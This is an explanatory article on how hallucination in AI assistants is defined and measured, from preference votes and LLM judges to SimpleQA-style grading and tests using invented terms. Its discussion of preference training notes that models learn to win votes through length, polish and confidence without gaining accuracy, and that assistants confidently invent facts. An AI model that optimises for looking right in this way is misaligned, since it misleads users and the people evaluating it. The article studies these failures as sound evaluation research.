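# Hallucination and factual accuracy in instruction-tuned AI assistants, and how they are measured

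## How assistants are trained and why they came to be judged by preference

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. Their developers have trained them further to answer requests. Assistants write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood or invention a hallucination. The term covers anything from a wrong birth date to a citation of a scientific paper that does not exist.

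Trustworthy figures for how often assistants hallucinate are surprisingly hard to find, partly for historical reasons. When the first freely available rivals to ChatGPT appeared in 2023, their makers mostly compared them by asking which of two answers a reader liked better. They had good reasons for that choice, but a reader can like a false answer. Those models are long obsolete, but the comparison method they made popular is still in use.

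### From predicting words to answering requests

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well from the ones before it. The model learns a good deal about the world this way, because it can hardly predict the word after "the capital of Tanzania is" without something like the fact. But predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Given a question, a pretrained model may continue with more questions, as a quiz page would, instead of answering.

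Instruction tuning closes much of that gap by training the model further on examples of requests and good answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. The prediction task stays the same. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) describes a set-up in which the model reads the whole exchange, but the training program scores its predictions only on the assistant's words, so it learns to write answers and not requests. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers, and trained on some 13,000 prompts.

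Training on human preferences comes last. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers then trained a separate network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. This allowed reinforcement learning to run without the contractors. InstructGPT answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the algorithm adjusted InstructGPT towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the instruction-tuned version. Judged by contractors' preferences, this worked very well. They preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger without the extra training.

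Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately rather than inferring it from that preference. They had contractors mark hallucinations, and they ran the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Where the aims conflicted, contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. By the researchers' own account, the model learned to maximise something slightly different from what they cared about.

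### How a preference evaluation works

The same kind of vote can compare finished assistants. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for the better reply, a tie, or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

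The simplest summary of such votes is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a given opponent. Win rates become awkward once there are dozens of models, some of which have rarely met. Statisticians have a standard remedy, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each model a strength, written *a* for model A and *b* for model B, and suppose that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

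Fitting the ratings means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 75 votes out of 100, and B beats C in two votes out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so A's strength is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above B's, and B's is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above C's. That puts A 1.79 above C, and the formula predicts that A would win about 86% of votes against C, even though no votes compared them directly. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so the ratings only measure how models compare with each other, and the top-rated model may still be poor.

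LMSYS initially published Elo ratings, the version of the same idea used in chess. In June 2023, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed ratings based on 42,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was rated 1227, and two small open models, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, were rated 1061 and 930. On the usual Elo scale, the 166-point gap between GPT-4 and Vicuna means that GPT-4 should win about 72% of the time. The reward model in preference training uses the same formula to compare single answers instead of whole models.

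Human votes take time and money, so researchers turned to the LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers overall. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this method. The judge receives the question, both answers and instructions, and returns a short explanation and a verdict. Accuracy is one of six factors the instructions list, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. In a variant, the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10. Excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. This agreement is impressive, but it is about preference, and two judges can prefer the same wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues conceded that their score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity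 into one number.

They also found faults in the judges. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, so they began judging each pair in both orders and counting only consistent wins. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude nearly always preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list. That weakness is no longer general. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o had almost no preference. The third fault, accepting incorrect answers, bears more directly on factual accuracy. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on questions it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve each question first and then gave it that answer as a reference, the failures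 fell to 3.

### Three releases from 2023

On 13 March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released the model Alpaca (*Alpaca*, 2023). They made it for under $600 by instruction-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's pretrained model LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The five student authors then blindly compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's on everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the authors acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

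Later in the post, they acknowledged that hallucination seemed to be a common failure for Alpaca, "even compared to text-davinci-003". For example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. The two models were about even on preference, and the team had the impression that Alpaca made more things up, but they did not measure how often either model did so.

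Vicuna followed on 30 March. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), claimed that the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though a footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team used GPT-4 to generate questions, kept ten in each of eight categories, and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT scored 693, so Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's.

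The other totals in the same table show how little that percentage means. Plain LLaMA-13B, with no instruction tuning, scored 513 points out of 800, which was 74% of Vicuna's total in the same comparison. Evidently even weak answers scored very high on this scale. Vicuna's total also depended on which model it was compared with: it scored 704 points next to Alpaca and 638 next to ChatGPT on the same questions. The announcement warned that Vicuna might have limitations in "ensuring the factual accuracy of its outputs", but gave no error rate.

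In May, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested in *LIMA* how little instruction tuning a model needs. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training, and had crowd workers compare its answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

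The workers had to imagine that they had asked the question themselves and say which answer was better. Nobody asked them to check facts. In some smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded helpfulness on a six-point scale, where the criteria for the top grade include headings, bullet points or numbered lists, but not truth. The paper lists the labour of writing good examples and an occasional weak answer as limitations, but does not mention factual accuracy. In one of its sample dialogues, Buzz Aldrin steps onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. The error is in a story the user requested, which makes it forgivable but also easy to miss.

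Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it a format. If they are right, the change that a preference test detects after tuning on 1,000 examples is also mostly a change in format. Other researchers soon objected to how people were interpreting such tests. In June 2023, Wang and colleagues criticized claims of parity with ChatGPT for relying on a small set of tasks and mostly on ratings by other models. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tuned smaller models on LIMA's examples and found that they did better than models tuned on far more data when GPT-4 was the judge, but worse on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. An experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, also in 2023, contradicted the parity claims more directly.

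### Why preference was a sensible choice

Preference evaluation is still reasonable, because most of what people want from an assistant has no single correct answer. Question answering and classification made up about 18% of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For a request such as writing a wedding toast, a reader's judgment is about the best evidence available.

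The older tests also missed what users valued. On the June 2023 leaderboard, plain LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the instruction-tuned Alpaca-13B scored 48.1. Arena voters rated Alpaca 104 Elo points higher. Their preference makes sense, because it is hard to get a straight answer out of a pretrained model. More worryingly, the same numbers can also be read as showing that voters saw a much better assistant when its knowledge, as measured by MMLU, had hardly increased.

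Arena users also ask their own questions, so there is no fixed list of test items for a developer to train on. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, whom Chiang and colleagues expected to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the later total at over 3 million votes. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether rankings based on these votes follow factual accuracy.

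Comparing is also easier than grading. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs because they doubted they could get so many strangers to apply one marking scheme, and later data support their choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People's standards rose but their rankings stayed the same, which is what one would hope for from a method meant only to rank models.

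LLM judges also cost less than human evaluators. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly", whereas an LLM can judge answers to 80 questions without any hired raters. For a university group that had spent a few hundred dollars on training its model, the saving must have been decisive.

The low price of these votes doesn't cover careful checking. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a random sample of Arena battles blind, with access to a search engine and instructions to check the facts. Each battle took them three to five minutes. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the difference between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

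## What counts as a factual error, a hallucination and an abstention

Anyone checking an assistant's facts needs both a way to look them up and rules for unclear cases, such as an answer that was true last year or a true answer that cites a nonexistent paper. Researchers have settled such cases in different ways, often without saying so. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressions of uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

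### Errors and what lies behind them

A factual error is a statement about the world that is false when the assistant makes it, regardless of how the error arose or how sure the assistant sounded. An outdated answer is a factual error that used to be true, usually when the developer collected the training text. A repeated misconception, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, was never true, but people have written it so often that the model learned it.

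A claim is unsupported if the relevant source does not back it up, whether or not the claim is true. For example, if an assistant says that a report puts unemployment at 5% but the report gives no figure, the 5% figure is unsupported even if it is correct.

A deliberate falsehood is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Whether a language model ever does this is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that some philosophers object even to the word "hallucination", because someone who hallucinates misperceives the truth, whereas a model is indifferent to it. If a model answers a question wrongly but gets it right when it is reworded, the model had the information, but the wrong answer could still have been an ordinary slip. People who know that Noah built the ark will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind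 Moses took aboard, and Kim and colleagues found that models also make errors of this sort. Proving that a falsehood was deliberate would take evidence of a purpose, which a test of factual questions does not provide.

It is hard to sort errors into these kinds just by reading them. Alpaca's answer that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam was once true, and people still make the same mistake. The answer could be outdated, a repeated misconception or a guess. It is certainly a factual error, and someone filling in a visa form probably doesn't need to know which kind.

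### Rival definitions of hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is the definition closest to everyday use. A related *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds that the falsehoods are stated confidently. Its example is the question of what PGGB stands for, which is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". This is the sense of "hallucination" to assume when a writer doesn't define the term.

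An older definition of hallucination compares the text with a source document instead of the world. Before chatbots, most language generation meant summarising, translating or describing something the user supplied. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition from that period as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) finds that researchers' classifications of such faults in programs that turn data into text are unclear, and proposes a synthesis based on logic. A sentence can follow from the data, contradict the data, or do neither. For example, if the data give only the score of a football match and the text adds that it rained, the addition neither follows from the data nor contradicts them, and it may well be true. The older definition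 is even harder to apply to assistants, because most questions come without a document, so nothing in the answer follows from a source.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, divides hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations are errors about the world. They may contradict a known fact, as in the claim that Edison invented the telephone, or fabricate something that can't be verified, such as a "Parisian tiger" driven to extinction by the building of the Eiffel Tower. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, a supplied text or the answer's own logic. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it gives a different location for the source of the Nile than the article does. The distinction is useful because factuality has to be checked against the world, while faithfulness can be checked against text the checker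 already has.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that output should count as a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, whether or not it is factually correct. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers "Tokyo", it makes a factual error, since the right answer is Paris, but it does not hallucinate, because the answer agrees with its training data. Now suppose the model is given a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document. If it answers "Paris", it hallucinates, because the document says otherwise, even though the Games really were in Paris. Under this definition, repeating a popular misconception is not a hallucination if the training data contain it.

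This distinction makes sense for developers, because teaching a model to abstain will reduce invented answers but won't add any knowledge, while connecting it to a search engine may correct outdated answers. The definition is awkward for everyone else, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders can't check what a model was taught. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume every leading model was trained on, and by asking about things that don't exist, which can't be in any model's training data. Most other tests lack such a guarantee. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that SimpleQA, the best-known test of short factual answers, is hard to class as a hallucination test under this definition, because nobody has established that all its answers are in the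 training data.

Kim and colleagues also compare answers with facts about the world, but they count an error as a hallucination only if the model is confident. They argue that a model that says "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" has warned its reader, so a wrong date there is not a hallucination. They call a confident error a semantic illusion if the model gets the answer right under some other wording, instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if it never does. The labels become stable after about ten paraphrases. The distinction has some practical value, since the correction methods they tested worked far better on semantic illusions. However, their formal rule applies the label "semantic illusion" to any question that the model first failed to answer correctly and later got right, so it can count an honest "I don't know" as a hallucination.

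None of these definitions is likely to replace the others, but *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) suggests a way to work with several. Anyone who alleges a hallucination should first specify the reference world (the facts that count as true), what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In the Mars example, the dispute disappears once the question makes clear that the document takes precedence.

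### Three marks for every answer

Most tests of short answers avoid the word "hallucination" and grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) set this pattern in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with a single reference answer. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it is hedged. Every other answer is "not attempted", including abstentions such as "I don't know" and answers that leave out part of what the question asked for.

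This is much better than marking answers only right or wrong, because it distinguishes an assistant that abstains from one that guesses. It is still a simplification. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they sidestep the "definitional tangles" in their theory by assuming a fixed set of errors, much as a theory of telling cats from dogs need not specify how to label a photograph of both. That assumption is reasonable in a proof, but anyone grading real answers has to classify the ambiguous ones, and different graders classify them differently.

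If an assistant gives a true answer with an invented citation, the claim that the cited paper exists is a factual error. Under SimpleQA's definition, the whole response is still correct because nothing in it contradicts the reference answer. Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), written for the same test, an answer is incorrect if it "adds a false claim", so a strict grader would mark the same response incorrect.

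Wei and colleagues and the *Cortex* instructions also treat incomplete and vague answers differently. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold, and the reference answer is October 23, 2018. The answer "October 2018" is incomplete but contains no error. Wei and colleagues would grade it as not attempted, while the *Cortex* instructions count incomplete answers as incorrect and reserve "not attempted" for refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim. An assistant that often gives partial answers would therefore have a higher abstention rate under the first scheme and a higher error rate under the second.

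Hedged answers are harder to classify, because the marks don't always match the definitions. An assistant asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup might reply that Wout Weghorst did, and perhaps Virgil van Dijk, though it isn't sure. Only Weghorst scored, so the answer is marked incorrect. A right answer is likewise still marked correct if it is hedged. *SealQA* (2025) gives graders an example answer that names Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the speaker would have to double-check, and marks it correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to ignore such language. This approach is consistent, and it stops an assistant from avoiding every error by adding "possibly". But the count of incorrect answers then includes some that Kim and colleagues would not call hallucinations. OpenAI's page describes hallucination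 as confident error, yet it uses the SimpleQA error rate, which includes hedged errors, as the hallucination rate.

A lucky guess is a hallucination under some definitions but not others. An assistant that doesn't know someone's birthday and says "September 10" will be right about once in 365 tries. When it is right, every grader will mark the answer correct, and it can't be a hallucination if that means a plausible falsehood. By the standard of Bang and colleagues, it can still be one if nothing in the training data supports it. That view has some merit, because the habit that produced this answer will usually produce false ones. Asking the same question repeatedly can often reveal the habit, which a single answer can't. When OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

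An answer key can go out of date, just as an assistant's answer can. If a test still lists last year's prime minister, a grader will mark an assistant wrong for naming the new one. Wei and colleagues avoided this in SimpleQA by allowing only questions whose answers don't change. Question writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who it is in season 13. As a result, SimpleQA does not measure how often an assistant's knowledge is out of date.

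Graders must decide how close a numerical answer has to be to count as correct. One question in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, is how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913, and graders disagreed over approximately correct answers of this kind. No single margin of error suits every question. A slightly rounded number is harmless in a biography, but overestimating the capacity limit of a lift, an example Kalai and colleagues mention, could hurt someone.

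An answer marked "incorrect" may not be a factual error. Many tests compare the answer with a list of accepted wordings, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) that a failed match may only show that the list omitted a valid answer.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter doubts that hallucination is a yes-or-no matter. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a medical summary that wrongly reports vomiting. The error may change the treatment if the summary says the patient vomited, but it probably has no effect if the summary says the patient's wife did. A basketball report can also mislead without stating anything false, by following a sentence about one team's leading scorer with the points scored by an opposing player. Reiter would call that a hallucination because readers come away believing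 something untrue. This position is reasonable, but it would make grading much harder, since the grader would have to judge what readers will infer as well as what the text states.

### Abstentions that contain inventions

The only right answer to a question about something that does not exist is that it does not exist, so answers should be easy to mark. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a very large test on this idea. They invented terms by replacing half the words of real medical, scientific and legal terms, as in "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names of events, works and places by joining common patterns to rarer words, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any that appeared in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, or 62,411 in total.

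Jung and Gonen asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, and any that did not counted as a hallucination. In a check of 120 replies, its judgments matched those of four human markers about as well as the markers' judgments matched one another.

Six small open models took the full test. On average, they hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether something exists and in 33.4% when asked what it means. Overall rates varied much more between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong only 3% of the time when asked about existence but 35% of the time when asked about meaning. Models often seem to accept a question's assumption that the thing exists, but when the inventions were names, Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong about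 29% of the time on both questions. Greater size did not guarantee fewer hallucinations, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 hallucinated more than the 14-billion one. All these models are now well behind the best, and Jung and Gonen observed that commercial assistants with web search often do better because a search for an invented term finds nothing.

A low score on this test is not entirely good, because the three models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. The rule that "any information about it is a hallucination" is also too strict for some of the items. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase "levamisole dermatitis" could still sensibly say what it would mean.

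The more surprising weakness is that replies counted as abstentions can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand, drawn from different models and prompts. In 23 (35.9%), the model went on to make specific factual claims about related things, and in 11 (17.2% of the 64), those claims were false or described something that does not exist. The sample is small, and even if it was random, the true share of abstentions with false claims could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. In one example, about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B properly replied that no such event seems to be well documented. It then gave a story about a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

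The judge also counted a wide range of replies as abstentions, including asking for more context, answering a different question, and declining to give a date because the thing "is not something that was released at a certain point". The last reply implies that the thing exists, which is the mistake the test is meant to catch. An abstention only avoids misleading the user if the assistant adds nothing else or if whatever it adds is true. The three-way marking can't show this, because "not attempted" describes only the answer to the question, not the rest of the reply.

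### What a published rate has counted

OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 75% for its older model o4-mini, and Jung and Gonen report 86.7% for Gemma 3 12B on questions of meaning. These rates are not comparable, because OpenAI counted wrong answers to difficult questions about real things, while Jung and Gonen counted failures to abstain on questions about imaginary things.

The choice of definition can change an assistant's hallucination rate even when its answers stay the same. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. Seventy answers are right, and five more are right but cite an invented paper. Ten are confidently wrong, six are confidently out of date, and four are wrong but hedged. In the last five, the assistant says it doesn't know, but in one of them it also adds a false detail. Counting only confident wrong answers gives 16%. Counting every wrong answer gives 20%, and counting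 every reply that contains something false gives 26%. The developer could publish any of the three as the assistant's hallucination rate, and readers could not tell from the number alone which replies were counted.

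## Why a preference vote can miss a factual error

The makers of Alpaca and Vicuna trained small models on the answers of larger ones, and their preference tests suggested that the copies were nearly as good as the originals. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations that its users had posted online. They then had 71 crowd workers compare unlabelled answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

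The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15% after being trained to imitate ChatGPT, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17% to 10%. The crowd workers had judged the imitation models nearly equal to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT answered at least twice as many of these questions correctly.

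One pair of answers, to a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, shows how this could happen. Both are ways of training a program by reward. REINFORCE tries a series of actions, adds up the reward, and makes the actions more likely if the total was high. Luck affects the total, so the program learns from a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which learns to predict the reward. The actor, which chooses the actions, then learns from whether it did better or worse than predicted, and this makes training steadier. ChatGPT's answer explained most of this.

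The imitation model's answer looked much the same, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a conclusion beginning "Overall". According to its first bullet point, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. The second bullet point described a separate actor for each action in REINFORCE, which is also false. In the third, actor-critic methods were said to learn the policy and the actor simultaneously, but the actor is the policy, as the answer's first sentence had explained. The fourth again gave REINFORCE a critic. Gudibande and colleagues called the answer completely inaccurate, which slightly overstates the problem with the first sentence, but a student who relied on the list would learn nothing true. A careful reader could catch the third mistake without knowing the subject, but catching the others takes some knowledge or a search.

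The general argument that preference votes overlook errors goes like this:

1. People who vote on answers seldom check the facts.
2. Length, polish and confidence win votes.
3. A model can learn to write in this way without learning more facts.
4. So an assistant can win a large share of votes and still make many factual errors.

The imitation experiment is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it, so each premise needs its own evidence. Nobody counted the errors in the answers to the 255 prompts, so the workers may not have preferred many false answers. The 70% also includes ties, and a worker can find two birthday poems equally good without missing an error.

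### Do raters check facts?

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how many errors ordinary raters miss. Crowd workers marked errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several models, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully marked a sample of about 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

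The pay helps to explain the gap. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error in each. Someone who only has to pick the better answer has even less reason to look up facts.

Crowd workers also did worse than GPT-4 at finding factual errors in a comparison by Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), reported in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Both checked 100 answers to everyday questions from Reddit, and they agreed on whether an answer contained any error in 61% of cases. GPT-4 found errors in about half the answers, so a coin toss would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right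 in 77% of them. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, the workers would have been right only about 70% of the time overall, compared with about 91% for GPT-4.

One objection is that these workers were hurried and had no stake in the answers. Raters do better when they have the relevant information in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of answers with the source text in view. They expressed a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%) they chose the answer that an LLM judge had ranked as more correct. This is clearly better than chance, though the sample is small and the LLM judge could also have been wrong.

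Visitors to Chatbot Arena also ask their own questions, and sometimes they know the answer. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined which qualities Arena voters reward, using 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which answer in each pair was longer, more confident, more factually correct and so on, then compared the labels with the votes. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Factual correctness scored 0.11, the third-highest score after structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16).

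This is the best evidence against the first premise, and it rules out the idea that voters don't care about truth at all. But Gemini was judging which answer seemed more correct, and good formatting may have influenced it as well as the voters, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The premise still holds if "seldom" means that raters catch some errors, probably the glaring ones, but miss most others.

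### What wins votes instead

Missed errors would matter less if voters who missed them chose at random. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers to test what else sways voters. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and others had correct facts but spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes.

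They recruited 377 crowd workers to compare the versions in pairs, with a compulsory 20-second wait before each vote. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4 and an early Claude judged the pairs too. The researchers turned each group's choices into Elo ratings, as if each version were a player. The ratings for seven of the 12 versions were:

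| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes, long | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
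| Correct facts, grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

In the crowd workers' votes, a correct answer scored 121 Elo points lower when it was half as long, but only 66 points lower when it was filled with major errors. By the Elo formula, they would choose the long correct answer over the short one 67% of the time, but over the long answer with major errors only 59% of the time. The major errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and the art of "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

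Wu and Aji's table only partly supports their summary, which describes a bias towards answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, but only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, a negligible difference. GPT-4 and Claude rated answers with major errors above ungrammatical ones but below short correct ones. The experts rated answers with major errors below everything else in the table. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences in their ratings mean little, but this gap is large.

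The crowd workers may also not have been paying attention. Their ratings are all close to the starting value of 1000, as careless voting would tend to produce, and they agreed with the experts barely more often than chance would predict. However, inattention doesn't explain why length affected their ratings more than factual accuracy did.

Confidence has a similar effect, and it also changes how many errors people notice. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. Crowd workers reported factual errors less often in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones (2.2% of the time versus 7.1%), but the researchers found them more often (24.6% versus 12.5%).

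The reversal depends on the researchers' own labels for about 60 answers of each kind, and they acknowledged that these labels were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. It is safer to conclude that workers missed a much larger share of the errors when the writing was assertive.

Assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether confidence made answers seem better or good answers came across as confident. They estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it far less. Part of that difference may arise because workers agreed closely about what counted as a refusal but less closely about what was false, and unreliable labels make any effect look smaller.

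Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found a similar pattern in real Arena votes. They compared the answers in just over 5,000 pairs, excluding ties, on 29 properties. They measured length by counting words and had GPT-4-Turbo assess the other properties, such as friendliness and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then used a statistical model to estimate how often an answer would win if it were better on one property and equal on all the others. An answer with fewer minor errors had a 49% chance of winning the human vote, where 50% means no effect. The chance was 52% with fewer moderate errors and 63% with fewer severe errors. For GPT-4-Turbo's own preferences, the figures were 50%, 58% and 76%.

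People also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits. In most of the situations that Li and colleagues highlighted, including requests for advice and questions of knowledge, this was among the three properties people liked least. Findeis and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction. Sometimes "I don't know" is the only accurate reply, and a voter who can't tell that the other assistant's confident answer is invented will penalise the assistant that was right to abstain.

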